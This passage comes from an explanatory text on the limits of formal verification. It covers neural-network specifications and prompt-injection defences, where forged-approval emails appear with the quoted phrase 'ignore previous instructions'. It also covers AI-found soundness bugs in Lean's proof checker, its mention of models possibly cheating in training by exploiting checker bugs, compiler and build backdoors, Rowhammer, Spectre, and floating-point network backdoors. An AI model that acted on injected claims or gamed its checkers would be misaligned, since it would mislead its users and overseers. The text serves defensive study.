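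High test accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness either. A verification competition set 45 robustness properties for three networks that recognise traffic signs, the best of which was 96.45 percent accurate on German signs. No verifier proved any of the properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. Most of the successful proofs in the competition also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round their results.

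### A second network as the specification

Some researchers use another trained network in place of the missing definition. In one set of competition problems, a network called a generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a car ahead at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network and tries to prove that, for every distance in a narrow range and every allowed setting of the four numbers, the estimate falls in a slightly wider range. The two best verifiers proved 8 of these 21 properties and refuted 12.

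The generator draws a car ten metres away, so nobody had to define what one looks like. The empirical premise is that the generator draws it correctly and can produce everything the real camera might record. If its training images contained no fog, the proof probably doesn't cover fog. The two networks also learned together from the same images, so they may share mistakes that a proof of their agreement would not reveal.

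A simulator can take the generator's place. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues) proposes building specifications from simulators because nobody can formally specify which images a camera will deliver. Developers know whether a simulated street contains a pedestrian because they decide what to put in it. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues) defines a similar property for scenes. If a rendering procedure $R$ turns two scenes that are alike into images, the network should respond alike to both. This allows for changes such as moving a parked car, which are larger than small adjustments to pixels. It requires that $R$ produce the images a real camera would, and that someone define when two scenes are alike.

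The competition has a language version of this, covering questions to medical chatbots and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. For each question, the researchers changed letters and words and had a language model paraphrase it. Another network turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, a point in 30-dimensional space, and the researchers drew the smallest box containing those points. The verifier then had to prove or refute that a small classifier labels every point in the box as that type of question. The best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and refuting 662.

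A proof covers the infinitely many points in the box, but a user's wording may fall outside it. A point that refutes the property may also not correspond to any sentence. The empirical premise is that the box contains the ways people will ask the question and excludes sentences that mean something else. Testing this requires collecting sentences and having people judge what they mean.

### Specifying the car's behaviour

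Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest changing the problem. They think it may be unnecessary to specify the network that recognises pedestrians, because what people want is a car that doesn't hit anything. Their example is a car that must keep a minimum distance $\Delta$ from every object while it moves:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\mathit{moving}\rightarrow \mathit{distance}>\Delta\bigr).$$

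As before, $\mathbf{G}$ means "always". The formula has no terms for pedestrians or images, and it is closer to what passengers and pedestrians care about than local robustness is.

To prove it, however, engineers need a model of everything between the street and the brakes, including what the network outputs when someone steps into the road. The specification no longer contains the concept that nobody could define, but the proof now rests on an empirical premise about how often, and in what circumstances, the network recognises people.

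Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry propose that designers identify the assumptions about the surroundings under which the car is safe, and have the car check them as it drives. That works well for some assumptions, such as those about the car's own speed, which it can measure. Checking whether the camera has missed a person is harder because, as Alur and colleagues point out, a monitor usually lacks the right answers while the system is running. A radar could supply some of them, but the proof would then have to assume that the radar and the camera never miss the same person.

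*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) makes the premise more precise. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera and a neural network, it derives conditions on the network's outputs under which the whole system is provably safe, without using probabilities. Whether the network meets those conditions on a real taxiway is still an empirical question, but it concerns only the network's outputs rather than the whole aircraft.

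### Bounding the error and proving the rest

Engineers can also measure the size of perception errors and prove that the rest of the system tolerates errors that large. They call the assumed limit on the error a perception contract.

Suppose a car needs 12 metres to stop and must stay at least 2 metres from a stationary obstacle. The camera network estimates the distance, and the car brakes as soon as the estimate drops to 15 metres. If the estimate is never off by more than 1 metre, the obstacle is at least 14 metres away when braking starts, and the car stops at least 2 metres from it.

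The proof is simple arithmetic, so nearly all the doubt concerns the 1-metre limit. Suppose the error exceeds 1 metre in one image out of 10,000 during road tests. At 30 images a second, that happens about once every five and a half minutes. Most of these errors may be harmless because the next image corrects them. But a network that overlooks a man in dark clothing in one image will probably overlook him in the next one too. Besides the error rate per image, engineers therefore need evidence about how long errors last and whether the test roads resemble the roads where people will drive.

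*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds some of this uncertainty into a probabilistic guarantee. Its model of the system gives a range for each event's probability instead of a single figure, and a further step checks the model in the place where the system will operate.

### Whether a message is an instruction

For language models, even the set of possible inputs is hard to enumerate or define formally. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every text up to a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. Proofs become feasible if the allowed inputs follow a formally defined pattern, but emails from strangers, for example, follow no such pattern.

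Many defences against prompt injection define the user's words as instructions and everything else as data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this definition misses attacks and also blocks proper behaviour. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The statement is not an instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions would not flag it. Whether the agent should act on the statement depends on whether the approval is real. An agent that disregards everything in its emails would be safe from a forged approval, but it would also ignore a genuine one.

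Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their account on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what authority it is passed on. They apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. An attacker who gets the agent to accept a false answer to one of these questions can make a forbidden action look appropriate.

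To test existing defences, the researchers created 4,200 pairs of emails that differ in one clause, which either claims that the user's assistant already has authority to reply or says that an automated reply would be fine. Two detectors made by Meta, which see only the email, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where guessing scores 0.5. The test was hard because the researchers had deliberately left out phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and because no detector can judge a claim about the user's permission without knowing what the user permitted. This difficulty supports the argument, since it means that the text of an email alone isn't enough to determine whether it is an attack.

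The researchers also gave the emails to two language models, along with a user's request that did not authorise any reply. Meta's Llama 3.3 still replied to 54.0 percent of the emails that falsely claimed authority and 49.8 percent of the others. SecAlign, a version of Llama with extra training against prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2 and 85.1 percent. The false claims raised the rates by only three or four percentage points, so most of the unauthorised replies can't be due to them. In a separate test, neither model obeyed any of 4,300 injections written by people. But when asked to report suspicious content, SecAlign flagged only 54.6 percent of the injections, compared with 89.8 percent for Llama.

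Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a small theorem about the choice an agent faces. Suppose an email gives a new account number for a supplier. The supplier may have changed banks, or the email may come from an attacker who owns the account. If the agent can't tell the two situations apart, it pays with the same probability $p$ in both. It therefore pays the attacker with probability $p$ and refuses the genuine supplier with probability $1-p$. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more, however clever the agent is.

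The theorem applies only if such indistinguishable situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show that they always do. A trusted way to check the claim would remove the ambiguity. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents work more independently, because attackers can invent new circumstances endlessly and each check covers only some of them.

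The payment gate sets $p$ to 0 for every unsigned account, so it never pays the attacker in this example, but it also refuses the genuine supplier until the owner signs the new number. The owner can phone the supplier before signing, which provides evidence that the email doesn't contain. Someone still has to judge whether the email is fraudulent, but a person now does this instead of the language model.

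### Properties that need no such concept

Many useful properties don't involve concepts that lack a formal definition, such as "pedestrian". The ACAS Xu properties concern five numbers that describe the positions and movements of aircraft. Other competition problems test whether a network that plans the operation of a power grid keeps voltages and power flows within set tolerances. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of those 69 properties and refuted 6. Another set concerns controllers for simple machines and requires a proof that covers every state within fixed bounds, not just states near a few examples. The best verifiers settled all 12 of these, with 6 proofs and 6 counterexamples. All these proofs still rely on sensors and on models of the equipment.

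Agents have properties like this too, as one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own experiments shows. They wrote 100 email threads, each containing one request that the agent was allowed to carry out and another that would have it write to someone outside the organisation without approval. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65 percent of the threads. When the user explicitly said that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12 percent. The researchers counted a violation whenever the agent sent an email to an external address, which a conventional program can check. A gate on outgoing mail could therefore have prevented all of these violations, given a correct list of internal addresses. It would also have delayed external emails that the user wanted to send, until the user approved them.

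This reply works best for systems that can do serious harm only through a few actions that a program can check, such as payments. It is much weaker for a chatbot that gives medical advice, where the words themselves may cause the harm. A developer could prove that no answer contains a phrase from a fixed list, or that every answer includes an emergency phone number, and the chatbot could still recommend a fatal dose.

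## Can proof checkers, compilers and build chains be trusted?

Suppose the payment gate's specification matches exactly what the owner meant. The company still relies on a good deal of software between the proof and the program running on its server. Lean's kernel has to check the proof, and somebody had to compile the kernel. The proof probably uses results from a library. Another compiler turns the gate's source code into the program that handles the money. A fault in any of this software could leave the company with a "verified" gate that pays unsigned accounts.

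For years people trusted proof checkers largely because they had rarely failed. In 2026 researchers began to search them for faults with AI.

### Honest and malicious proofs

A Lean proof starts as source code written by a person or an AI. Lean turns the source into a proof term, a much longer formal object that spells out every step, and its kernel checks the term. Bugs in the software that produces the term can't make Lean accept an invalid proof, as long as the kernel is sound and actually checks the term.

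Lean source code may contain metaprograms, which can run arbitrary code while Lean builds the project. Someone who wants to cheat could use one to change the notation so that the theorem on the screen means something else, or to interfere with the kernel's memory. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends different checks for honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which may exploit faults on purpose. It classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious.

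### The faults of 2026

In March 2026, an AI-assisted search found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, the checker used in Anthropic's library project, and none in Lean's official kernel. Accepting a proof of falsehood is the worst error a checker can make, because every other statement can then be proved.

Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a soundness bug in Lean that the developers fixed on 22 July. A metaprogram could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) point out that a malicious metaprogram running there already had more direct ways to get an invalid proof accepted.

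Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of falsehood and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix an hour later. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* reports that Kumar used the bug in the launch of a company that relies on a different, verified checker, and that everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof could tell it was not legitimate.

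The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, list twelve repairs and extra checks. Five of them fixed confirmed soundness bugs, including the two from July. On 21 August the developers fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of falsehood, as described in the notes on *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel and one was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for Lean programs. The next main version, in September, included the same repairs. Its release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), explain that each of the three bugs needs a deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check proofs from untrusted sources.

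### Why a false proof passed two checkers

DeMillo and Lipton blamed the Collatz episode on blind spots that the two checkers shared. But according to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, and a single proof could exploit both.

De Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains how Kumar's proof passed both Lean's kernel and Nanoda. The kernel failed to inspect one expression in a certain kind of definition. Nanoda inspected that expression, but a version from the week before failed to check a name inside it. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old Nanoda would accept in the spot the kernel never inspected. Nanoda's developer had already fixed its bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

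The developers' account is more convincing because it identifies both bugs and explains how one proof got past them. DeMillo and Lipton were wrong about this case, but checkers sometimes share faults, as the release notes and the postmortem show.

| Fault | Official kernel | Nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression left unchecked in some definitions (July) | Affected | Unaffected, but had another bug | Affected |
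| Faulty test for whether something is a proposition (August) | Affected | Affected | Believed unaffected |
| Answers that depended on earlier comparisons (August) | Affected | Caught both known exploits | Not reported |
| Memory corruption in Lean's runtime (August) | Affected | Unaffected | Not reported |

Whether two checkers are independent depends on the fault. The third checker in the table, lean4lean, had the July fault because its developers had ported that part of the official kernel's code. Nanoda shared one of the August faults even though it is a separate program written in a different language, Rust.

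Two checkers with unrelated faults protect less well against an attacker than against an honest mistake. Suppose each checker independently accepts one flawed proof in a million. An honest mistake would then get past both about once in a trillion times. But an attacker doesn't pick flawed proofs at random, and needs only one that both checkers accept. The Collatz proof shows that an attacker can build such a proof by exploiting two unrelated bugs.

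Against an attacker, the relevant figure is the chance that both checkers contain an exploitable bug at the same time. If each checker had a 20 percent chance of containing one, the chance would be 4 percent for two checkers and 0.8 percent for three, assuming that the bugs arise independently and that a single proof can always exploit all of them. Extra checkers are still worth having, but help far less than a figure of one in a trillion suggests.

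People may also discover unrelated bugs at the same time. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the Nanoda bug came to light a week before Lean's, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the Nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had only just become strong enough to find such bugs. If so, a new model could find bugs in several checkers within days, even if the checkers share no code.

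### What the earlier record measured

Soundness bugs used to turn up slowly. Sozeau and colleagues wrote in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, now called Rocq. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls very few in Lean over many years. Paulson, who created the proof checker Isabelle, declined to gloat over the Collatz affair. He noted in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle had had soundness bugs too and that "a new and monstrous bug" might appear tomorrow.

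Those records come mostly from people who were trying to prove true theorems and would notice a soundness bug only if their ordinary work triggered it. Ordinary work could not have triggered the Collatz bug, because Lean's front end, which processes source code, catches the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. An attacker has to send the definition to the kernel directly. The low rate was good evidence about accidents but gave little evidence of what a deliberate search would find, just as replaying old prompt injections gives little evidence of what an adaptive attacker could do.

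The rate for the summer of 2026 isn't a reliable guide to later years either. It depends on how hard people searched and which models they used, and each repair leaves one fewer bug to find. If reports stop, that could mean few bugs remain or people have stopped looking.

This is a problem for anyone who wants more certainty about the checker's soundness than a test record can give, because soundness is also a claim about every input, as Kang and Kim noted. But the checker has an advantage over most tested programs. When developers fix a soundness bug, anyone can recheck the old proofs with the repaired kernel to find out whether any relied on the bug.

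### Verified checkers

Breitner argues that the real solution is a verified checker, one proven never to accept a proof of a false statement. A multi-year project to verify lean4lean was under way, but Breitner wanted something sooner.

On 30 July Breitner asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its own steps in set theory. Every Lean expression $e$ would stand for a set, $[e]$. Whenever the checker simplified $e$ to $e'$, it would have to prove that $[e]=[e']$, and whenever it decided that $e$ had type $t$, it would have to prove that $[e]\in[t]$. People could then trust each accepted proof without a theorem about the checker as a whole. The prototype handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, but the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it. By November he had created con-leche, which comes with a proof that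 the checker itself is sound.

A soundness proof for a checker has its own premises. The proof for con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent, and another proof checker has to check the proof. It also treats con-leche as a mathematical object, but people run con-leche as a compiled Lean program, which depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. A proof about its logic would not have protected it from the memory fault in August. Lean's other verified checker, con-ron, uses Rust, so it depends on the Rust compiler instead.

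Candle, the checker Kumar helped to write, has been proved sound down to the machine code, so its guarantee does not assume that an ordinary compiler worked correctly. The guarantee still depends on an accurate description of the processor. Candle also uses a different logic from Lean's, so it cannot check Lean's existing proofs directly.

### Checking in isolation

A sound kernel is no use if malicious code can bypass it. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, recommends checking proofs from untrusted sources with Comparator, a tool it launched in June 2026.

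The person who wants the proof first uses a trusted machine to write a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement but no proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that code should not be able to escape. It exports the proof as plain data and checks that data outside the sandbox, where the submission's code can no longer run. It confirms that the exported theorem and every definition it depends on match the challenge, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Finally, it runs the proof through one or more kernels.

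Isolation would have stopped three of the five confirmed soundness bugs in the August list. The other two, including the Collatz bug, survive the export and can be stopped only by another checker that catches them. The developers say users of Comparator must still assume that the sandbox holds, Comparator works properly, no bug affects all the chosen checkers at once, Lean's logic is sound, and the challenge states the theorem its author intended.

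Two practitioners, Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on whether this will be enough. Max bet that it won't, predicting that within a year an AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass Comparator, turn out to be flawed, and take Lean experts at least 48 hours to expose. Developers train models by rewarding proofs that a checker accepts, and Max points out that such training regularly produces models that cheat. Thomas also expects AIs to find and exploit more bugs, but thinks experts can examine the exported data in so many ways that a trick that gets past the kernel will look odd in some other test. Thomas worries most about a small trick in an enormous proof.

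Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. Max is less sure that this hasn't happened, because OpenAI has not made clear whether its models found bugs in a deliberate search or while trying to cheat in training. If they were cheating, a low rate of accidental bugs would be even less reassuring, because the training itself would be a search for them.

### Leaving compiled computation out of proofs

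Some proofs involve long calculations, such as checking thousands of cases. Lean's kernel can carry out the calculation one logical step at a time, or Lean can compile it into fast machine code, run it and accept the result as an axiom. The second method, native evaluation, makes the compiler part of the trusted computing base.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the security firm, using GPT-5.6, found a text-handling function in Lean whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. For a tiny slice of text at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code gave the whole original. Lean could therefore prove both that the slice was empty and that it wasn't, and from that contradiction it could prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug was outside the kernel, which had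 accepted the compiled answer as an axiom.

Users can exclude native evaluation from their proofs. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, and the fake proof of Fermat's theorem had an extra one. Since version 4.29.0, every compiled calculation adds its own axiom, so a reader can see how many such calculations a proof uses. This protects users only if somebody checks the list or a tool such as Comparator rejects any axiom that isn't allowed. Excluding native evaluation also rules out some proofs that would take too long without compiled code.

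Lean's kernel is also a compiled program, so checking a proof always relies on some compiled code. The kernel calculates with large numbers using GMP, a common arithmetic library. Older versions of GMP contain bugs that could make Lean accept false results in rare cases, and Lean now requires a newer version. Checkers that don't use GMP would have caught such errors.

### A compiler that hides its own changes

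Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines Lean's trusted code base as the source code of the checkers used. But a computer runs the binary, the machine code that a compiler makes from that source, and the binary may not match the source.

Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which DeMillo and Lipton cite, showed how an attacker could exploit this. C compilers are usually written in C, so people compile each new version with an older one. The attacker first adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the login program and inserts a secret password when compiling it. Anyone who reads the source would notice this code, so the attacker adds more code that recognises the compiler itself and inserts both additions when compiling it.

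The attacker compiles this version once, installs the binary and deletes the added lines from the source. The installed compiler still adds the secret password to the login program, and nobody could discover this by reading the source of either program. If someone rebuilds the compiler from the clean source, the installed binary adds the same changes to the new binary.

The same trick could make a proof checker accept one particular false theorem, or make the payment gate pay one particular account. A proof about the gate's source code would remain valid. In 2015, attackers circulated copies of Xcode, Apple's tools for writing apps, that added malicious code to the apps people built with them, although these copies did not reproduce themselves as Thompson's compiler did.

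David Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, brings in a second compiler. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler's binary, $s$ its supposed source code and $T$ another compiler for the same language. Write $c(s,T)$ for the binary that $T$ produces from $s$. The tester makes two binaries in turn,

$$X_1=c(s,T),\qquad X_2=c(s,X_1),$$

and compares $X_2$ with $A$, bit by bit.

$X_1$ will normally differ from $A$, because two compilers translate the same source into different machine code. But if $T$ is faithful, $X_1$ behaves as $s$ prescribes, so when it compiles $s$, its output $X_2$ should be the same binary that an uncorrupted copy of $A$ would produce from $s$. If $A$ is uncorrupted and was built from $s$ in this way, $X_2$ and $A$ match. If $A$ contains Thompson's additions, they differ, because $X_2$ was built from clean source without using $A$. Wheeler applied the method to the GNU C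 compiler and to a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, where the comparison exposed the corruption.

The method assumes that $T$ doesn't contain a matching attack on $s$. $T$ may have other faults, provided it compiles $s$ correctly. The compiler must also produce the same bits each time from the same source, because otherwise something like a time stamp could cause a mismatch. The operating system and the comparison program must not falsify the result. Even then, a match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, which could itself contain a bug or a visible back door.

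Wheeler's method needs two compilers for the same language, which are easy to find for C but not for Lean. Checkers written in different languages provide some of the same diversity. An attacker who corrupts Lean's compiler gains no control over Nanoda, though a corrupted Rust compiler could affect both Nanoda and con-ron.

### Libraries and builds

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely connected with the prime numbers. The proof is a Lean project that relies on Mathlib and has 17 million lines in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read closely.

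Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the project from source, which took 52 hours on a 20-core machine. He searched every file for commands that might bypass the kernel and found none that installed an unchecked result. But he downloaded Mathlib already compiled from its official store and Lean as a finished binary, and he trusted both as delivered. He also wrote two programs to trace everything the proof depends on. Their results matched on all 1,478,219 items, but Schiller does not count this as two independent checks, because both programs read the same data through Lean's own tools.

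Schiller was answering a critic, Nielsen, who had noticed that one geometric condition in the proof was just "True". Anything satisfies such a condition, so Nielsen concluded that the proof was empty. Schiller confirmed the observation but rejected the conclusion. A pointless step doesn't invalidate a proof if the conclusion still follows from the axioms by the rules. Nielsen's mistake is easy to make with a proof nobody has fully understood, and it shows how much people depend on the checker when they can't follow the argument.

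Checking an exported proof removes much of the need to trust a library. The export includes the library results that the proof uses, so an independent checker examines them too. A sound checker would reject a false theorem in Mathlib, but it would not detect a wrong definition.

Attackers can target ordinary software through its build system, which downloads and combines a program's parts. In 2024 Andres Freund discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. The attacker had hidden malicious code in test files, and an altered build script added it to the finished library. That script was in the published release packages but not in the public source repository, so a proof about the ordinary source code would have missed the attack.

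One defence is a reproducible build, in which several people build a program separately and compare the results byte for byte. The comparison will reveal if one person's machine has added something, but it won't detect a corrupted compiler that everyone downloaded, because the files will still match.

### The gate's own compiler

With a sound checker and a trustworthy library, the proof would establish that the gate's source code never pays an unsigned account. The company still has to compile that code, and even a compiler with no bugs or backdoors can break the guarantee if the proof is based on an incorrect definition of the programming language.

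Suppose the gate is a C program that adds two positive integers and refuses the request if the total is negative. On most processors, a total that is too large wraps round to a negative number, so the test seems to catch it. But the C standard doesn't define what happens when signed integers overflow. An optimising compiler may therefore assume that overflow never happens and delete the test, because the total could then never be negative. If the proof relied on wrapping, it would not apply to the compiled program on the server.

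Writing the gate in Lean would not remove the problem. The compiled version of the function that Trail of Bits examined disagreed with its logical definition, and a proof about the gate would cover only the gate's logical definition. Lean's runtime may also have bugs. In *Who watches the watchers*, Gopinathan used AI to test lean-zip, a verified compression program, and found a memory bug in the runtime.

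The company could use a verified compiler, such as CompCert for C, which comes with a proof that the machine code does what the source code specifies. Or it could prove the property directly about the machine code, as Lim and colleagues did for 123 libraries. A buggy or even malicious compiler then wouldn't matter, because a proof about a corrupted binary would fail. This is the strongest defense against Thompson's attack on a verified program, but it doesn't protect the proof checker. It also takes more work, since machine code is longer than source code and each new version of the program needs a new proof. It requires a formal description of the processor, and someone has to make sure that the server runs the same binary that the proof describes.

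### Where people stop checking

Each remedy depends on other software, so somebody has to decide when to stop checking. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records one such decision. A day after Alpöge's release, they declared "full confidence" in the proof.

They gave four reasons. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the project and produced the same exported file. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem in that file matched Mathlib's statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages, including Lean's official kernel and the two verified checkers, had accepted the file.

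*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Nanoda took about 28 minutes to check the proof and con-leche just over three, both on large machines. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer development version of con-leche. The theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which showed that the proof had not used native evaluation. This mattered because Alpöge's project used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the fault Trail of Bits had found in compiled code.

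The evidence for the Riemann proof is very strong, but it comes from running programs and comparing their results. No theorem ended the regress of checking the checkers. The communities stopped once an error could go undetected only if several different programs failed on the same file. They also published the file, so anyone who writes a better checker can test it again.

The company can copy most of this for its gate by exporting the proof, running it through several checkers, at least one of them verified, and repeating the process whenever a new version comes out. It would benefit from the scrutiny that mathematicians and AI companies have given those checkers. Dozens of volunteers rebuilt Alpöge's project within a day, but nobody outside the company is likely to rebuild its payment gate, so the binary on its server will get only the checks that the company pays for.

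## Do the hardware and the world behave as the model says?

If the company proves that its gate's machine code has the property, it no longer has to trust a compiler, but the proof then needs a mathematical description of the processor. A proof about a neural network also needs a description of how the computer handles numbers, and a proof about what an AI agent does to people or property needs a world model.

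### What seL4 takes for granted

The developers of the operating-system kernel seL4 publish a list of what their proofs assume. In the original paper, Klein (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and reported that the team had proved everything else. The current list, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, no longer includes the compiler on processors where an automatic tool checks the compiled kernel against its C code. It still includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of boot code. The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, which means that nobody has tampered with it and it runs within its operating conditions.

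Some devices, such as network cards, can use direct memory access (DMA) to write to memory without going through the processor. A misbehaving device could overwrite the kernel this way. The proof assumes that the system has no such devices or that they don't misbehave. As someone explained on the seL4 mailing list, the kernel can't in general enforce this, so whoever deploys seL4 has to validate it for their own system. If the company ran its gate on seL4, it would have to check its own network card and driver.

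The seL4 developers argue that their list reduces what people must trust from many thousands of lines of code to a few small, specific pieces. Their argument applies the third view, but they also accept the second view's main claim that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to validate them by other means.

### Rowhammer and Spectre

The assumption that the hardware works correctly includes many claims that nobody had thought to write down, such as the claim that the contents of memory change only when something writes to them. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported that accessing the same row many thousands of times in quick succession can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. They found this effect, known as Rowhammer, in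 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, researchers at Google used it to take control of a Linux machine from an ordinary program.

Suppose an attacker can run a program on the gate's server and use it to flip bits. Changing an account number on the payee list would fail because the signature would no longer match, but flipping a bit in the gate's code might change the instruction that refuses a payment. The proof covers only four kinds of step that the gate and its users can take, and these don't include flipping a bit in the code.

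Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in 2018, exploits the way processors save time by predicting what a program will do next. Before a program reads entry $i$ of a list, it usually checks whether the list has an entry $i$. The processor predicts the result from earlier checks and starts reading before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards what it read, and the program's variables are the same as if the read had never happened.

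An attacker supplies valid positions until the processor predicts that the next one will also be valid, then supplies a position outside the list, where a secret is stored. Suppose the secret byte is 83 and the program uses whatever it reads to look up an entry in a second table. The processor copies entry 83 into its cache, a small and fast memory, before it detects the mistake. The attacker then times a read of each entry in the table and finds that entry 83 is the fastest, which reveals the byte.

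Formal processor models usually describe the values in registers and memory, but not what is in the cache or how long a read takes. Such a model can't represent the Spectre attack, so someone could use it to validly prove that a program keeps its secrets even though the program leaks them on real hardware. seL4's developers acknowledge that their hardware model leaves out some channels through which information can leak. Their proof of confidentiality excludes timing, so Spectre doesn't contradict it.

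Rowhammer can undermine almost any proof about software on an affected machine, whereas Spectre affects only secrecy. The gate holds no secret, because checking a signature doesn't require the private key. But if the owner signs accounts on the same server, Spectre could leak the key, and an attacker could then sign any account.

### Where processor models come from

People usually write a formal processor model from the manufacturer's manual, which may contain errors. Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019) formalised 3,155 instruction variants for the x86-64 processors found in most PCs and servers, and ran the model on more than 7,000 test cases. The tests exposed errors in the reference manual and in other formal models.

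*Sockeye* (2025) presents a language for turning hardware manuals into formal descriptions. A verification tool then tries to prove that the described chip has the security properties its designers intended. When the tool finds a counterexample, engineers can try it on a real chip to learn whether the manual or the hardware is at fault. In manuals for eight chips, this method uncovered two critical documentation errors, reproduced two known hardware bugs and revealed a previously unknown vulnerability.

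Manufacturers don't promise that their chips match the manual. Intel (2026) warns in a programming reference that its products may contain errors that cause them "to deviate from published specifications". Downing (2026), in *Intel lists Hyper-Threading bug as 'No Fix'*, reports a current example that affects three generations of Core processors. A thread, one of the instruction sequences a processor runs side by side, can be abnormally delayed, which leads to unexpected behaviour. Intel does not disclose which instructions trigger the delay or how long it lasts. A firmware update may reduce the problem. If the only effect is a delay, the gate still pays only signed accounts, but a car's controller that was proved to always react within ten milliseconds could react too late.

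A chip can also be faulty even when its design is sound. Operators of large data centres have found processor cores that occasionally produce wrong results without reporting an error. A proof about the design doesn't cover these faults, so operators look for them by running programs with known answers.

### Networks verified with exact numbers

Computers usually do the arithmetic for neural networks in floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format can't represent $2^{24}+1$, and rounds it to $2^{24}$. In that format,

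$$(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}=0,\qquad (2^{24}-2^{24})+1=1.$$

The result therefore depends on the order of the operations. It also depends on the format, because the 64-bit version gives 1 both times.

Many proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows how to construct images that exploit the rounding errors, and concludes that a verifier that ignores these errors offers no guarantee against malicious inputs. Some verifiers allow for rounding, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that this isn't enough. Their bounds are valid for the answer that exact arithmetic would give, but the deployed network may give a different answer, depending on the number format, the hardware, the software library and even how many images it processes at once.

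To demonstrate this, Szász and colleagues hid backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One backdoor depends on a sum that adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts $\omega$, a number so large that adding 1 leaves it unchanged. In that order, the total is 512 and the network works normally. If $\omega$ comes first, rounding removes every 1, the total is 0, and the backdoor activates. A verifier that adds the numbers in the written order computes a total of exactly 512 and so misses the backdoor.

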